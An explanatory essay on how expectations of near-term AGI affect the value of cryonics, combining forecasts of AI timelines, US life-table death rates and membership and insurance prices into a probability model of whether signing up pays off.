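# How expectations about near-term AGI change the case for cryonics

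## What does cryonics offer, and where does AI enter the decision?

Cryonics is the practice of preserving a person's body or brain after legal death, usually at very low temperature, in the hope that later technology can return the person to conscious life. Robert Ettinger made the first serious proposal in his 1964 book *The Prospect of Immortality*. A few organisations now offer the service, but nobody has ever revived a preserved person. In *Cryonics*, the philosopher Daniel Story (2024) counts hundreds of people already preserved and thousands more who intend to be.

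Signing up is therefore a bet on future technology, and for most of the field's history, people who signed up expected that technology to be far off. Song and Dever, in *Brain Freeze*, quote Ettinger imagining surgical machines that would work on frozen brains for decades or even centuries. In recent years, more people have come to expect that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches skilled humans across nearly all mental work, will arrive within years or a few decades and speed up medicine enormously. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, wrote in August 2026 that it would be possible to cure most human disease in roughly five to ten years. Anyone who believes that has to reconsider what cryonics is for.

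### What happens after death

When possible, the work starts before death. When a member is close to dying, Alcor, an Arizona organisation and the largest in the field, may send a team to wait nearby around the clock. Once the heart stops, an independent nurse or doctor pronounces legal death. The team then puts the "patient", as the field calls the person, in an ice bath, restarts circulation with a chest-compression machine, and gives drugs to limit clotting and oxygen damage. The aim is to keep the brain supplied with blood while it cools, not to restart the heart.

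Surgeons next replace the blood, over about three hours, with a cryoprotectant, an antifreeze mixture that lets well-soaked tissue solidify like glass instead of filling with ice. Cooling to −196 °C takes roughly two more weeks. The patient is then stored in a vacuum-insulated flask of liquid nitrogen. Members choose whether to have the whole body stored or only the head.

Many cases go very differently. Some members die suddenly, alone, or abroad. After many hours without circulation, blocked blood vessels can keep the cryoprotectant out. Alcor then freezes the patient without it, which Alcor itself describes as devastating to cell structures.

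Storage itself does very little further harm. Song and Dever calculate that at the temperature of liquid nitrogen, chemical reactions run so slowly that one second's worth of ordinary change takes 48 days. The storage flasks need no electricity, only a delivery of nitrogen every few weeks. The danger is that the deliveries, or the payments for them, will stop. The early organisations relied on relatives to pay, and families typically stopped after a year or two. The Cryonics Society of California ran out of money, and its patients thawed, except for James Bedford, whom the society had preserved in 1967 and who is still in storage.

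Organisations now want the money up front. A member pays an annual fee while alive and usually takes out life insurance to cover the bill at death, which Story puts at $80,000 or more. According to Alcor's *The Biology of Cryonics*, any money left after the procedure goes into a trust, and the interest buys nitrogen indefinitely.

Nobody knows how to revive a cryopreserved person. Proponents hope that some later technology will either repair the body or scan the brain in enough detail to run its processes as software, which is known as whole brain emulation or uploading. Song, who has spent a career developing preservation methods, writes that no complex organism has gone through the full procedure and been revived. Holger Reinsch, who heads a cryogenics centre at a refrigeration research institute in Dresden, told Fortune (2024) that reviving a person is still a remote prospect.

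Defenders of cryonics claim that a well-preserved patient is not yet dead in the sense that matters. By the criterion that the computer scientist Ralph Merkle sets out in *Information-Theoretic Death*, a person is dead when the structures that hold memory and personality are too damaged for any technology ever to recover them. Cremation certainly causes this much damage, but a stopped heart does not cause it immediately. Whether today's preservation causes it is an open question, and the best available numbers are guesses. *Physician estimates of the feasibility of preserving the dying for future revival* (2026) reports the guesses of 334 American doctors, whose median answer was a 25.5% chance that preservation under ideal conditions keeps enough information for revival. Nearly half of them also called revival by this route somewhat or very implausible. Few physicians have special knowledge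 of how brains store memories, so the figure reflects educated opinion, and it leaves out everything that goes wrong when conditions are not ideal.

### Ettinger's argument

Ettinger's case for signing up hardly depends on the size of that number. "Clearly, the freezer is more attractive than the grave," Ettinger wrote. People who are frozen get more life if the science succeeds, and if it fails they stay dead, as they would have anyway. Story restates the argument in game theory terms in order to attack it. In this version, cryonics is a weakly dominant strategy, meaning that it does at least as well as the alternative in every case and better in some. People still find the argument persuasive. A cardiologist writing for AARP, the American organisation for older people, gives "Doing nothing guarantees one outcome" as the reason for having signed up.

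The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky made the same case more forcefully in *You Only Live Twice* (2008), calling the decision massively overdetermined at the prices of the time. The essay mentions AI only in its opening lines, where Yudkowsky sets aside a disagreement with a co-blogger about how fast an AI could improve itself and turns to an issue that seemed much simpler. In 2008 one could still treat the two subjects separately. Yudkowsky also wrote that signing up for cryonics expresses at least a little hope in the future, and many people who follow AI have since lost that hope.

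Ettinger's comparison starts with somebody who is already dead, but the person who has to decide is usually far from death. Alcor rarely accepts people who were not members before they died, so the decision often comes decades before death. The Cryonics Society's *13 Surprising Things We've Learned About Cryonicists* summarises a survey of 244 people involved in cryonics, whose average age was 43. (The respondents came mostly from online cryonics groups, and only about 55% had completed the paperwork.) A 43-year-old is deciding whether to pay for a service they may not need for forty years. That choice differs little from Ettinger's if everybody eventually dies, but it differs a lot if medicine might cure aging first.

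### Three conclusions from the same forecast

Superintelligence is AI far more capable than any human in nearly every field. Many people expect it to follow AGI, some of them quickly. A person's timelines are their probabilities for when either will arrive, and short timelines put most of the weight on the next ten years or so. Longevity escape velocity is the point at which medical progress adds more than a year to a person's remaining life expectancy for each year that passes. After that point, aging is no longer a main cause of death, but accidents such as car crashes and falls still are. The date of longevity escape velocity matters more for cryonics than the date of AGI, and nobody knows how long the gap between the two would be.

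The last term is p(doom), a person's probability that AI causes human extinction or a comparable permanent catastrophe. Extinction would leave nobody to refill the flasks that hold cryonics patients. A catastrophe with survivors, such as a permanent loss of human control, might leave the flasks intact but change who decides whether to revive the patients.

People have drawn three conclusions from short AGI timelines. Some think cryonics is unnecessary because AI-driven medicine will cure aging before most people now alive die of it. Others think it is worthless because AI will kill everyone and the stored patients will be lost too. Still others think it is more valuable because a person could still die shortly before the cure arrives, and would then have only a brief wait for revival.

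People with similar expectations about AI often reach different conclusions about cryonics. In an online discussion in early 2025, one participant assumed short timelines and high risk, and wondered why so few cryonics supporters had publicly changed their minds. This person noted that Yudkowsky had grown quieter on the subject as p(doom) rose. Another participant accepted both premises but thought they worked in opposite directions, since the risk makes cryonics less attractive while the short wait makes it more attractive because society has to hold together for less time. A third expected catastrophe and thought cryonics was not a bad idea, but had never found it worth the tens of hours it would take to sign up.

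The same thing happened that October, when somebody who put the chance of existential catastrophe at 90% asked how cryonics could still make sense. An Alcor member agreed that a greater chance of dying in such a catastrophe makes cryonics a worse deal, but was still a member. Another reply compared signing up to going to college, or to any other plan that assumes an ordinary next twenty years, because skipping it gains a person very little if extinction comes. That is a fair answer as long as the cost is small. A handful of forum comments can't show how common each view is, but they do show that people can agree about AI and still disagree about whether to sign up.

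### The decision in one line

A good deal of this disagreement comes from people looking at different parts of one calculation:

**net value = D × P × S × R × V − C**

The first four letters are probabilities, each conditional on the ones before it, so they can be multiplied together. V and C can be measured in money or in years of good life, as long as both use the same unit.

| Letter | What it stands for | What short timelines do to it |
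|---|---|---|
| D | The chance of dying before cures arrive | Down: there are fewer years in which to die |
| P | The chance of being preserved with enough information intact | Either way, probably not far: AI may improve the methods, but someone who dies soon gets today's |
| S | The chance that the store and civilisation last until revival | Either way: the wait is shorter, but AI may bring the catastrophe |
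| R | The chance that revival is then achieved and offered | Up for "achieved"; either way for "offered", which depends on who or what is in charge |
| V | The value of the life gained | Either way: the life could be very long and good, or bad |
| C | The expected cost | Down: a cure would end the need for fees and premiums |

To keep the terms from overlapping, D covers only ordinary deaths, such as those from cancer or a road accident, that leave other people around to carry out the preservation. Someone who dies in a catastrophe that kills everyone gets nothing from cryonics, but D excludes that death, so P doesn't apply to it.

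The method is old. In *Breaking Down Cryonics Probabilities*, the blogger jefftk (2011) divided the process into getting frozen, staying frozen and being revived, listed about two dozen ways to fail, and multiplied the chances of avoiding each one. *Should You Sign Up for Cryonics?* (2026) offers a similar interactive calculator. The 2011 list's examples of how everyone might die include nuclear war, a comet and nanotechnology, but not AI. The model also has no D, since it assumes that jefftk lives "until some point when I died", an assumption that hardly needed defending in 2011.

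Invented numbers can illustrate the effect of D. For a person in their sixties who expects no cure in their lifetime, let D be 0.9, P 0.3, S 0.5 and R 0.4, which gives a 5.4% chance that cryonics ends up saving them. If the same person has short timelines, D drops to 0.15, P stays the same, and the shorter wait and better technology raise S to 0.6 and R to 0.7, so the chance falls to 1.9%. For someone who is dying this week, D can be left out, and the same changes to S and R raise the chance from 6% to 12.6%. "Unnecessary" and "more valuable" can therefore both be correct, the first for a healthy person deciding whether to join and the second for a member on their deathbed. Halving S to allow for a high p(doom) brings the dying patient's chance back to 6.3%, about where it began, and the healthy person's to below 1%.

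In these terms, Ettinger treats C as negligible and V as never negative, so any positive probability is enough. Short timelines make both assumptions harder to defend. Story's main objection is that V could be negative if whoever revives the patient keeps them in a life that is not worth living and that they cannot end. Story's examples of who might do this include superintelligent AI. Story also doubts that anyone can judge V in advance, since waking in a distant future would change a person's preferences along with their surroundings. A ten-year wait would seem to change both less, though perhaps not if superintelligence arrives in that time. Some defenders instead treat V as enormous. The bioethicist David Shaw, in Story's account, likens cryonics to Pascal's wager and calls the possible benefits "virtually infinite". If V were truly infinite, no estimate of D or S could ever change the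 decision to pay the annual fee, which is hard to accept.

If the value of revival, V, is large but finite, the cost, C, matters. In 2011 jefftk estimated that certain revival would be worth at most about $10,000 a year to him and that membership and insurance would cost about $300 a year, so the chance of revival had to be better than 1 in 33, or 3%. The invented figure of 5.4% for long timelines is above that threshold, while the 1.9% for short timelines is below it. But someone who expects to pay for ten years instead of thirty spends a third as much in total for the same revival, which lowers the threshold to about 1%, and 1.9% is then enough. Whether a healthy person with short timelines should sign up therefore depends heavily on whether the cost falls as fast as the chance of dying.

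## If AI may soon cure aging, who would still die too early?

People who call cryonics unnecessary are claiming that D, the chance of an ordinary death before cures arrive, is small. For that to hold, four things have to be true of the same person:

1. AGI comes soon.
2. Cures for aging follow quickly.
3. The cures reach this person.
4. The person lives until then.

Moderate doubts about each premise combine into a large doubt about all four. Someone who gives each premise an 80% chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, has a 41% chance of all four being true and therefore a 59% chance of dying first. What counts as "soon" or "quickly" also depends on a person's age. A cure in 2050 would arrive in time for most people who are 30 now, but too late for nearly everyone who is 80. So the first three premises need dates before anyone can judge the fourth.

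### When might AGI arrive?

Forecasts from 2026 lie decades apart, partly because the forecasters are dating different events.

The latest dates come from *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, a Forecasting Research Institute survey of AI experts and superforecasters (people with strong records in forecasting tournaments). In April and May, the institute asked whether most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Its strict definition requires a commercially available system to outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave such agreement an 80% chance. If the panel does agree, the median expert expects that to happen in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The superforecasters'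 median was 2047.

The 2050 figure is conditional on AGI being developed. Multiplying by the 80% chance of that gives roughly a 20% chance of AGI by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, so AGI only becomes more likely than not in the late 2050s. However, the definition of AGI requires more than medicine needs. A system that excelled at biology but was mediocre at law wouldn't qualify, yet it might still cure cancer. The panel may also be underestimating the pace of progress. Its median expert predicted that by the end of 2026 the best AI would complete 3.4-hour software tasks with 80% success. Before the survey closed, a new model had already reached 3.1 hours.

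The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel gives a much earlier date in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026). Patel expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within months, and to be at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030. Earlier in the year, Patel would have put superintelligence most of a decade away. The forecast changed largely because of progress in mathematics, where AI went from barely solving school competition problems in 2024 to solving a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours. Patel thinks AI research will progress the same way, because a lab can quickly measure whether an idea has improved a model.

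Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, is less sure of that. In Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), Erdil and Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, disagree mainly about an intelligence explosion, in which AI speeds up its own improvement. Erdil gives about a 20% chance that one produces AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo puts it above 50%. Their disagreement depends mainly on how far AI systems could improve themselves with a fixed supply of computing power. Erdil doubts that the evidence supports ten years of progress in six months.

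Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040, ten years before the panel expects AGI. If full automation includes physical work, it is also a harder milestone than the panel's AGI.

### How long from AGI to a therapy that works?

None of those dates is the date of a cure. Patel's reasoning in particular doesn't carry over well to medicine. A computer can check a proof in hours, but finding out whether a drug works usually means giving it to people and waiting.

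Dario Amodei has given several versions of the best-known forecast for medicine. In a 2024 essay, according to The Decoder, Amodei speculated that AI could cure most diseases and double human life expectancy within five to ten years of the arrival of powerful AI. In January 2026, Fortune (2026) reported that Amodei expected AI as capable as all humans within two years. Together, these statements imply cures between 2033 and 2038 if the AI arrives at the end of those two years. The August 2026 statement about what would be possible in five to ten years implies 2031 to 2036. In September, according to Sina's *Anthropic CEO：AI有望在未来10年内“治愈大多数疾病”* (2026), Amodei added the condition that researchers would have to use AI at every stage of biomedical research and development.

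Amodei made the boldest version of this claim in November, in a video for prospective buyers of Anthropic's shares. He said that cancer, Alzheimer's, heart disease and mental illness would be "relics of the past" in less than a decade. That goes further than the August statement, because a disease can persist long after it becomes preventable or curable. Measles, for example, still kills many thousands of children a year, although there has been a vaccine since 1963.

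Doctors and drug developers objected at once. *Can AI cure cancer?* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Germany's former health minister, Karl Lauterbach, called the ten-year goal impossible. *Eli Lilly CEO becomes latest to push back* (Marcus, 2026), a scathing post by Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of AI companies, collects several more objections. The medical researcher Eric Topol, who is very optimistic about AI in health, also called the goal impossible. Dave Ricks, who runs the drug company Eli Lilly, called it unlikely, because much of biology is still unmapped and "randomized human proof is the long pole in the tent". Another critic said a drug needs five to eight years in clinical trials. The head of a cancer drug company noted that a drug entering trials today would reach patients in the 2030s, and thought it more realistic to turn advanced cancer into a chronic disease.

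Amodei was selling shares, and Ricks sells the drugs that AI might replace, so neither is neutral. But the objection about trials is still sound. If AI that can design the cures arrives around 2030 and the trials take five to eight years, the first cures come between 2035 and 2038, even if designing them takes no time. Amodei also concedes that the industry has little to show so far, and Constantin (2026), in *Dario Amodei admits AI companies have not delivered on their promises*, quotes him calling this the most accurate criticism of AI companies.

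A trial of a therapy that greatly slowed aging could show the benefit within a year, provided that researchers tested it on old people. Moderna's Covid vaccine took about nine months from its first human dose to emergency authorisation, because the need was urgent, funding was available and infections were common enough to show a difference quickly. Deaths among old people are also common enough, since around 5% of 80-year-olds die each year. In a trial with 1,000 treated and 1,000 untreated people of that age, about 50 of the untreated group would die in the first year, compared with about 25 of the treated group if the therapy halved the death rate. Chance alone would produce a gap that wide less than one time in a hundred. Researchers would still need five years to find harm that takes that long to appear, and animal tests and manufacturing would add more time.

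Curing the diseases in Amodei's video might also not cure aging. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom makes the stronger assumption that superintelligence will develop rejuvenation therapies that restore the old and sick to "full youthful vigor". In his simple model of when to launch superintelligence, everyone's death rate drops to that of a healthy 20-year-old as soon as a launch succeeds. That simplification is reasonable for his purpose, but it leaves out the few years between launch and treatment, which matter most to an 80-year-old deciding about cryonics.

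### How long from a therapy to a patient?

After a therapy works in a trial, regulators still have to approve it, and somebody has to manufacture it, pay for it and give it to the patient. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan expect AI to keep improving quickly, but argue that human and organisational change will set the pace of its effects. They are writing about AI in general, but medicine looks like one of the stronger cases for their view because the law requires some of the slow steps.

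Even Amodei allows for a long delay in poor countries. In his 2024 essay, as quoted by Sherwood News, he estimates that perhaps half of AI's health benefits would reach the poorest countries within five to ten years. A well-insured patient in a rich country would probably wait less, and a dying patient who gets into a trial might not wait at all.

Optimists reply that AI could also shorten these delays by finding ways to show that a drug is safe without long human trials, planning its production, and training the people who deliver it. Patients might also travel to countries with looser rules. Some of this seems likely if AI matches the best experts in every field. But governments would have to accept the new kinds of evidence, and they could refuse for years after it became reliable.

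For illustration, suppose that it takes five years to get from AGI to a first working therapy against aging, and two more before an ordinary patient in a rich country can have it. Seven years is brisk by the standards of the drug industry. Adding it to the three forecasts gives an early, a middle and a late date:

| | AI milestone | First working therapy | Access for the patient |
|---|---|---|---|
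| Early: Patel's date for AI that matches the best experts | 2030 | 2035 | 2037 |
| Middle: Erdil's median for full automation | 2040 | 2045 | 2047 |
| Late: the expert panel's median, if AGI comes this century | 2050 | 2055 | 2057 |

From the end of 2026, those access dates are about 10, 20 and 30 years away.

### Who lives long enough?

Official life tables make the fourth premise much easier to put numbers on. They record the share of people who die at each age. At the death rates in the US life table for 2023, from the National Center for Health Statistics, the chances of dying within a given time are approximately these (within a point or two):

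| Age now | Within 5 years | Within 10 years (early cure) | Within 20 years (middle cure) | Within 30 years (late cure) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 1% | 2% | 5% | 11% |
| 50 | 2.5% | 6% | 18% | 40% |
| 65 | 7% | 18% | 49% | 88% |
| 80 | 26% | 56% | 96% | over 99% |

For a 30-year-old, the "unnecessary" argument holds even with the late date, because about nine in ten would live to see it. An 80-year-old is more likely than not to die before even the early date. If cures were in every pharmacy by the end of 2031, the most optimistic reading of Amodei's August statement, a quarter of today's 80-year-olds would have died by then. The choice of forecast matters most for people between these ages. A 65-year-old has about an 18% chance of dying too early if Patel is right, and an 88% chance if the panel is right.

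The figures are averages over the healthy and the sick, so a fit 65-year-old who has never smoked can expect to do better. They are also based on death rates staying at 2023 levels until the cure arrives. This probably makes them too pessimistic if AI is speeding up medicine, because useful drugs would arrive before the cure.

In the table, the risk of death doubles roughly every eight years between the ages of 50 and 80. Treatments that halved every risk would therefore give an old person the death rate of someone about eight years younger. This would help, but the risk would climb back to where it started within eight years. If treatments removed nine-tenths of the risk, an 80-year-old would face about the same risk as a person in their early fifties, and could expect to live for decades while better treatments were developed. This is how longevity escape velocity would work in practice.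 The 80-year-old would only have to survive until the first really big improvement, and then until the next one, rather than until the final cure.

It also matters whether the therapy can reverse aging or only stop it. If it only stops aging, someone who takes it at 30 keeps a yearly risk of death of about 0.15%, which is nearly as good as a full cure. Someone who takes it at 80 keeps a yearly risk of about 5%, and half of such people would die within fourteen years. The old need the kind of rejuvenation Bostrom describes, which could well take longer to develop than a drug that slows aging.

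A serious diagnosis can matter more than age. Suppose doctors give a 30-year-old even odds of surviving two years. If the risk stays constant, this patient has an 82% chance of dying within five years and a 97% chance within ten, which is far worse than the average 80-year-old's prospects. An early cure for that disease would greatly improve those odds, and the patient might get it through a trial long before it reached pharmacies. But a forecast that most diseases will be curable by 2036 is only weak evidence that this one will be curable by 2028.

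Bostrom notes that in rich countries most deaths between the ages of 20 and 25 have external causes, such as accidents. Medicine against aging would prevent few of these deaths, but they are rare. Bostrom calculates that if the death rate of healthy people in their early twenties, about 0.07% a year, lasted for life, people would live for around 1,400 years on average.

### What does that make D?

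Using a single date for the cure ignores much of the uncertainty. For someone who thinks the early, middle and late dates are equally likely, D is the average of the last three columns of the life table. They might also allow a one in five chance that no cure comes in their lifetime, because AGI doesn't arrive, aging proves too hard to cure, or the therapy never reaches them.

| Age now | D if a cure is certain to come by one of the three dates | D with a one in five chance of no cure |
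|---|---|---|
| 30 | 6% | 25% |
| 50 | 21% | 37% |
| 65 | 52% | 61% |
| 80 | 84% | 87% |

The extra doubt quadruples the 30-year-old's D and hardly changes the 80-year-old's. A young person's D depends almost entirely on whether a cure comes at all, while an old person's depends on when it comes. The median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel gives a one-in-five chance that most of the panel won't have agreed before 2100 that AGI exists, so one in five is not an extreme figure. Today's 30-year-olds would be over 100 by then. A young person who says "I'll live to see the cure" is therefore relying mostly on the first three premises, for which the life table provides no evidence.

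A young person does have time to find out, though. If AI has transformed medicine by 2040, a person who is now 30 will know it at 44, and if it hasn't, they will still probably have decades in which to reconsider. An 80-year-old has no such second chance. (Whether a small D makes cryonics a bad purchase is a separate matter, since the cover may also be cheap.)

The earlier example calculation used an invented figure of 0.15 for a person in their sixties with short timelines. That figure now looks about right for a 65-year-old who is confident of a cure within about nine years, but it would be far too low if the same person had any real doubt about the date.

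Many of the people who worry about AI timelines are young or middle-aged, and their parents' risk of dying before the cure may be a more pressing question for them than their own. On the early date, a healthy 30-year-old with two 65-year-old parents has about a 2% chance of dying before the cure, but the chance that at least one parent dies before it is about a third. On the middle date, the chance of losing a parent rises to about three quarters. If the parents are 80, it is about four in five even on the early date. These figures treat the parents' deaths as independent, which is not quite true of couples, but the error is small compared with the uncertainty about the cure. Someone who has reasonably decided that they probably won't need cryonics themselves may still have a reason to discuss it with an elderly parent.

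## Is cover against an unlikely early death worth its price?

A healthy 30-year-old who expects a cure for aging by 2037 has about a 2% chance of dying before it comes. Cryonics can still be worth buying against a risk that small, depending on its price. Many 30-year-olds with children buy life insurance against the same risk, and they don't consider the money wasted when they survive.

### The fire-insurance reply

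In early 2014, a cryonics member offered $500 to anyone in an online discussion who could persuade them to cancel. The member had signed up partly because the cost was low. The largest expense was $50 a month for life insurance.

One commenter answered that people should have been estimating the chance that cryonics both works and turns out to be needed. If it works, it is less likely to be needed. Much of the chance that it works comes from futures where technology advances enormously within a century or so, because over a longer wait the organisations are more likely to fail or to lose their patients to accidents and wars. But such rapid progress may well also save a fairly young person from dying. Cryonics therefore helps only if progress is fast enough to revive patients before they are lost, but too slow to prevent their deaths.

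Another participant had seen several people make this point and then withdraw it. Nobody refuses to buy fire insurance in 2014 on the grounds that fires will do negligible damage in 2075. The premium covers this year's risk. If the risk later falls, the premium will fall too, and the owner can cancel.

A third person gave the example of someone who is 90% confident of living another 40 years, with cures and revival both arriving at the end of that time. Cryonics would then have only a tenth of the value it would have if death were certain to come first. The defender of the insurance argument replied that someone in that position would also pay only about a tenth of the lifetime cost, because they would pay premiums priced for a 10% risk of death and then cancel. The third person accepted that the ratio of benefit to cost would therefore stay about the same.

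The reply is easier to test with the cost written out. Let F be the price of preservation at death, and M everything a member pays regardless of their risk of dying. If the insurer charges exactly for the risk, C equals D × F + M, and the net value of signing up becomes:

**D × (P × S × R × V − F) − M**

If M were zero, D would affect the size of the gain but could not turn it into a loss, so anyone who would pay for preservation on their deathbed should also pay for a year's cover, however unlikely they are to use it. The argument therefore depends on M, because a small enough D makes the cover a bad buy if M is above zero.

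### Costs that ignore the risk

Alcor's membership dues rise with age at joining, but more slowly than the risk of death. According to its *Membership Dues*, members pay $15 a year for each year of their age when they join, so someone who joins at 30 pays $450 a year. Someone who joins at 65 pays about twice as much but is nine times as likely to die within ten years. *The Total Cost of Biostasis*, which compares five providers' prices as of September 2025, uses the same rate and gives $220,000 as Alcor's minimum for whole-body preservation.

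The next table combines these prices with the US death rates for ten years of cover. It assumes insurance with no profit margin, and the last column shows the total cost divided by the chance of death.

| Age at joining | Chance of dying within 10 years | Insurance priced exactly to the risk | Ten years' dues | Cost per preservation carried out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 2% | $4,400 | $4,500 | $445,000 |
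| 50 | 6% | $13,200 | $7,500 | $345,000 |
| 65 | 18% | $39,600 | $9,750 | $274,000 |
| 80 | 56% | $123,200 | $12,000 | $241,000 |

Dues add about a tenth to the effective price for an 80-year-old, so the fire-insurance reply is roughly right for old people. For a 30-year-old, dues double the effective price, which makes the reply wrong by a factor of two.

Real premiums for young people do follow their risk of death. Tomorrow Biostasis, which offers cryonics in Europe, quotes term insurance for whole-body storage from $30 a month. That is $360 a year for about $235,000 of cover, or 0.15% of the payout, which is also a 30-year-old's yearly risk of death. But membership costs another €500 a year, about $590, which is more than the insurance. For people who want only their brain stored, premiums start at $7 a month, and the membership fee is then nearly nine-tenths of the total cost.

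Some of the fixed burdens of signing up aren't financial. The process can take tens of hours, whether the cover lasts for five years or fifty. *Would You Like Another Plate of This?*, a long complaint about the state of cryonics, also lists marital discord, ridicule and strain on the family while a member is dying. It gives a rough guess of $500,000 to $750,000 in 2010 dollars for the lifetime cost of joining Alcor at 35 for whole-body preservation, including what the money could have earned elsewhere. A member who cancels after ten years avoids most of that cost, but conflict with a sceptical spouse would probably start in the first year.

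Short timelines affect the case for cover mainly by removing the later years, which are better value. A 30-year-old deciding whether to pay for 2027 faces the same risk of death and the same price that year whether a cure for aging comes in 2037 or 2057. Alcor's *FAQ* compares joining young to saving for retirement, since insurance is cheaper for the young and they might not qualify for it later. But people who expect medicine to keep them young have less use for an arrangement used mainly in old age. They have to justify this year's cover by this year's risk of death, which is so low at 30 that each preservation costs the most then.

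### Which way of paying suits short timelines?

The choice of insurance policy affects how much money an early cure would waste.

Term insurance covers a fixed period, such as 20 years, at a constant premium. Whole-life and other permanent policies last until death. To keep the premium constant for life, the insurer charges young people more than their current risk warrants and uses the surplus to cover them when they are old. Hoffman, in *The cost of cryopreservation*, assumes a premium of 0.5% of the payout each year for one of the cheaper permanent policies. For $220,000 of cover, that is $1,100 a year, more than three times what a 30-year-old's risk would justify.

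At that rate, the person in the 2014 example pays 20% of the payout over 40 years for a 10% chance of dying. If they would otherwise have paid for 55 years, then by the time they cancel they have paid nearly three-quarters of the lifetime premiums, not a tenth. So the fire-insurance reply works for term insurance but fails badly for permanent cover. (A whole-life policy builds up a cash value, some of which the owner can recover by cancelling, but the type that Hoffman priced usually doesn't.)

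Actual quotes show a similar gap. Around 2021, a 25-year-old reported a quote of $88 a month for $100,000 of whole-life insurance. Their mother, who was about 65, got quotes of $272 and $397 for the same amount. Another member paid $10 a month for term cover and suggested that people with short AGI timelines might care mainly about the next 20 years.

People can also pay the whole price in advance. Alcor offers a refundable version, in which it keeps the money in an insured bank account, and a permanent version, in which it refunds nothing but the member never pays dues or fees again. For a 30-year-old who wants $220,000 of cover, the choices compare roughly like this:

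| Way of paying | Cost over the first 10 years, before dues | If a cure has come by then | If it hasn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Term insurance | About $3,400 at Tomorrow's lowest rate | Cancel, with little wasted | Cover may end, or cost much more |
| Permanent insurance at Hoffman's rate | $11,000 | Most of the surplus is lost, unless the policy has a cash value | Cover continues at the same premium |
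| Refundable prepayment | $220,000 tied up | Get the money back | Cover continues, but the price may have risen |
| Permanent prepayment | A large sum, which Alcor calculates for each person | The money is gone | Nothing more to pay |

The refundable version still costs about $8,800 a year if the money could have earned 4% a year after inflation. It mostly suits people who are dying and can't get insurance. The permanent version is the worst fit for short timelines. It protects the buyer from later price rises, as Alcor's *50th anniversary business model* explains, but someone who expects a cure within ten years has little reason to pay for that protection.

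Lifetime memberships involve the same choice on a smaller scale. Tomorrow's lifetime membership costs €9,999, the same as twenty years of annual fees. The Cryonics Institute, a cheaper American organisation, charges $1,250, which a member recovers after a little over nine years. Lifetime membership there also lowers the price of preservation from $35,000 to $28,000. Even if a cure arrives on the early date, it costs about the same as paying annually.

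The oddest fit for a buyer with short timelines is an offer from Nectome, an Oregon start-up that preserves the brain and body chemically before cold storage. In spring 2026 it sold $20,000 discount cards, each good for a free preservation after ten years and a partial discount before that. In one example from an online discussion of the offer, which assumes a full price of $250,000, a buyer who needs the procedure before the ten years are up would still have to pay $112,500. The card therefore gives full cover only from about the time such a buyer expects to stop needing it. Nectome staff also acknowledged that early buyers were taking a risk by paying before the company's first centre had opened.

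### Why not wait and see?

Term insurance can run out too early if the buyer's forecast is wrong. Someone who buys ten years of cover because they expect a cure by 2037 could be 40, ill and uninsurable when the cover ends. Alcor warns that it will cancel a membership if the policy ends and the member can't replace it. Both Alcor and *The Total Cost of Biostasis* recommend a term policy that the holder can convert to permanent cover, and the latter specifies conversion without a new medical exam. This is probably the best choice for somebody with short timelines, since it costs little unless they convert it, and they can still get permanent cover if AI takes longer than they expected.

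A life table understates the risk of waiting without any policy. A 30-year-old who puts off the decision for five years has only about a 1% chance of dying in that time, but a greater chance of getting a diagnosis that makes insurance unaffordable. People who get such a diagnosis are also the most likely to need preservation.

People who haven't signed up in advance may still be able to buy cryopreservation, at a higher price. Tomorrow charges non-members €230,000 instead of €200,000. Suspended Animation, a company that sends standby teams for Cryonics Institute members, adds $20,000 for last-minute customers. Alcor adds $25,000 when a member signs up somebody else, and $50,000 when a non-member does.

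For a rich person, waiting could be cheaper. A 30-year-old with a 2% chance of paying Tomorrow's €30,000 surcharge over the next ten years would pay €600 on average, compared with €5,000 in membership fees. But waiting fails if the person dies without warning, and it requires €230,000 in cash at a difficult time. Most people who put off signing up don't have that much. Yudkowsky guessed in *You Only Live Twice* that more people had died while putting off signing up than had been preserved.

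### Young people die in the wrong ways

A death with weeks of warning is much more suitable for preservation than one with none, but the calculation so far has treated all deaths as equally suitable.

Harms, in *Nectome* (2026), calls the delay after death the big problem with cryonics. Without oxygen, the walls of the brain's smallest blood vessels swell and clots form. At normal temperatures this begins within minutes, and after about a quarter of an hour most of the brain is mostly cut off from the fluids meant to protect it. Harms thinks that most cryonics clients wait more than a day between legal death and preservation, and gives only a 15% chance that the fluid adequately reaches the most important regions of a typical client's brain, but thinks some information probably survives even in bad cases. Harms, an AI safety researcher, bought two of Nectome's cards and wants the company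 to succeed, so Harms isn't a neutral judge of its competitors.

Most deaths in the early twenties have external causes, such as car crashes and overdoses, that leave a standby team no time to arrive. The body may not be found for hours, a head injury can destroy the brain directly, and the authorities often want an autopsy. Cryonics works best after death from chronic disease, but term insurance, the cheapest policy, usually ends before the ages when most such deaths occur. One participant in the 2014 discussion concluded that term insurance is therefore useless for cryonics, because only chronic disease leaves a brain in good enough condition and it mostly kills the old. That overstates the problem, since some people get cancer at 35 and some accident victims live for days in hospital.

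To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose P is 30% for an expected death and 5% for a sudden one. If two-thirds of a 30-year-old's possible deaths are sudden, compared with a quarter of a 65-year-old's, then overall P is about 13% for the 30-year-old and 24% for the 65-year-old.

Insurance doesn't correct for this difference. A low D lowers the premium, but a low P doesn't, because the insurer pays the same amount whether the preservation goes well or badly. Fire insurance, by contrast, pays enough to rebuild the house, whatever kind of fire it was.

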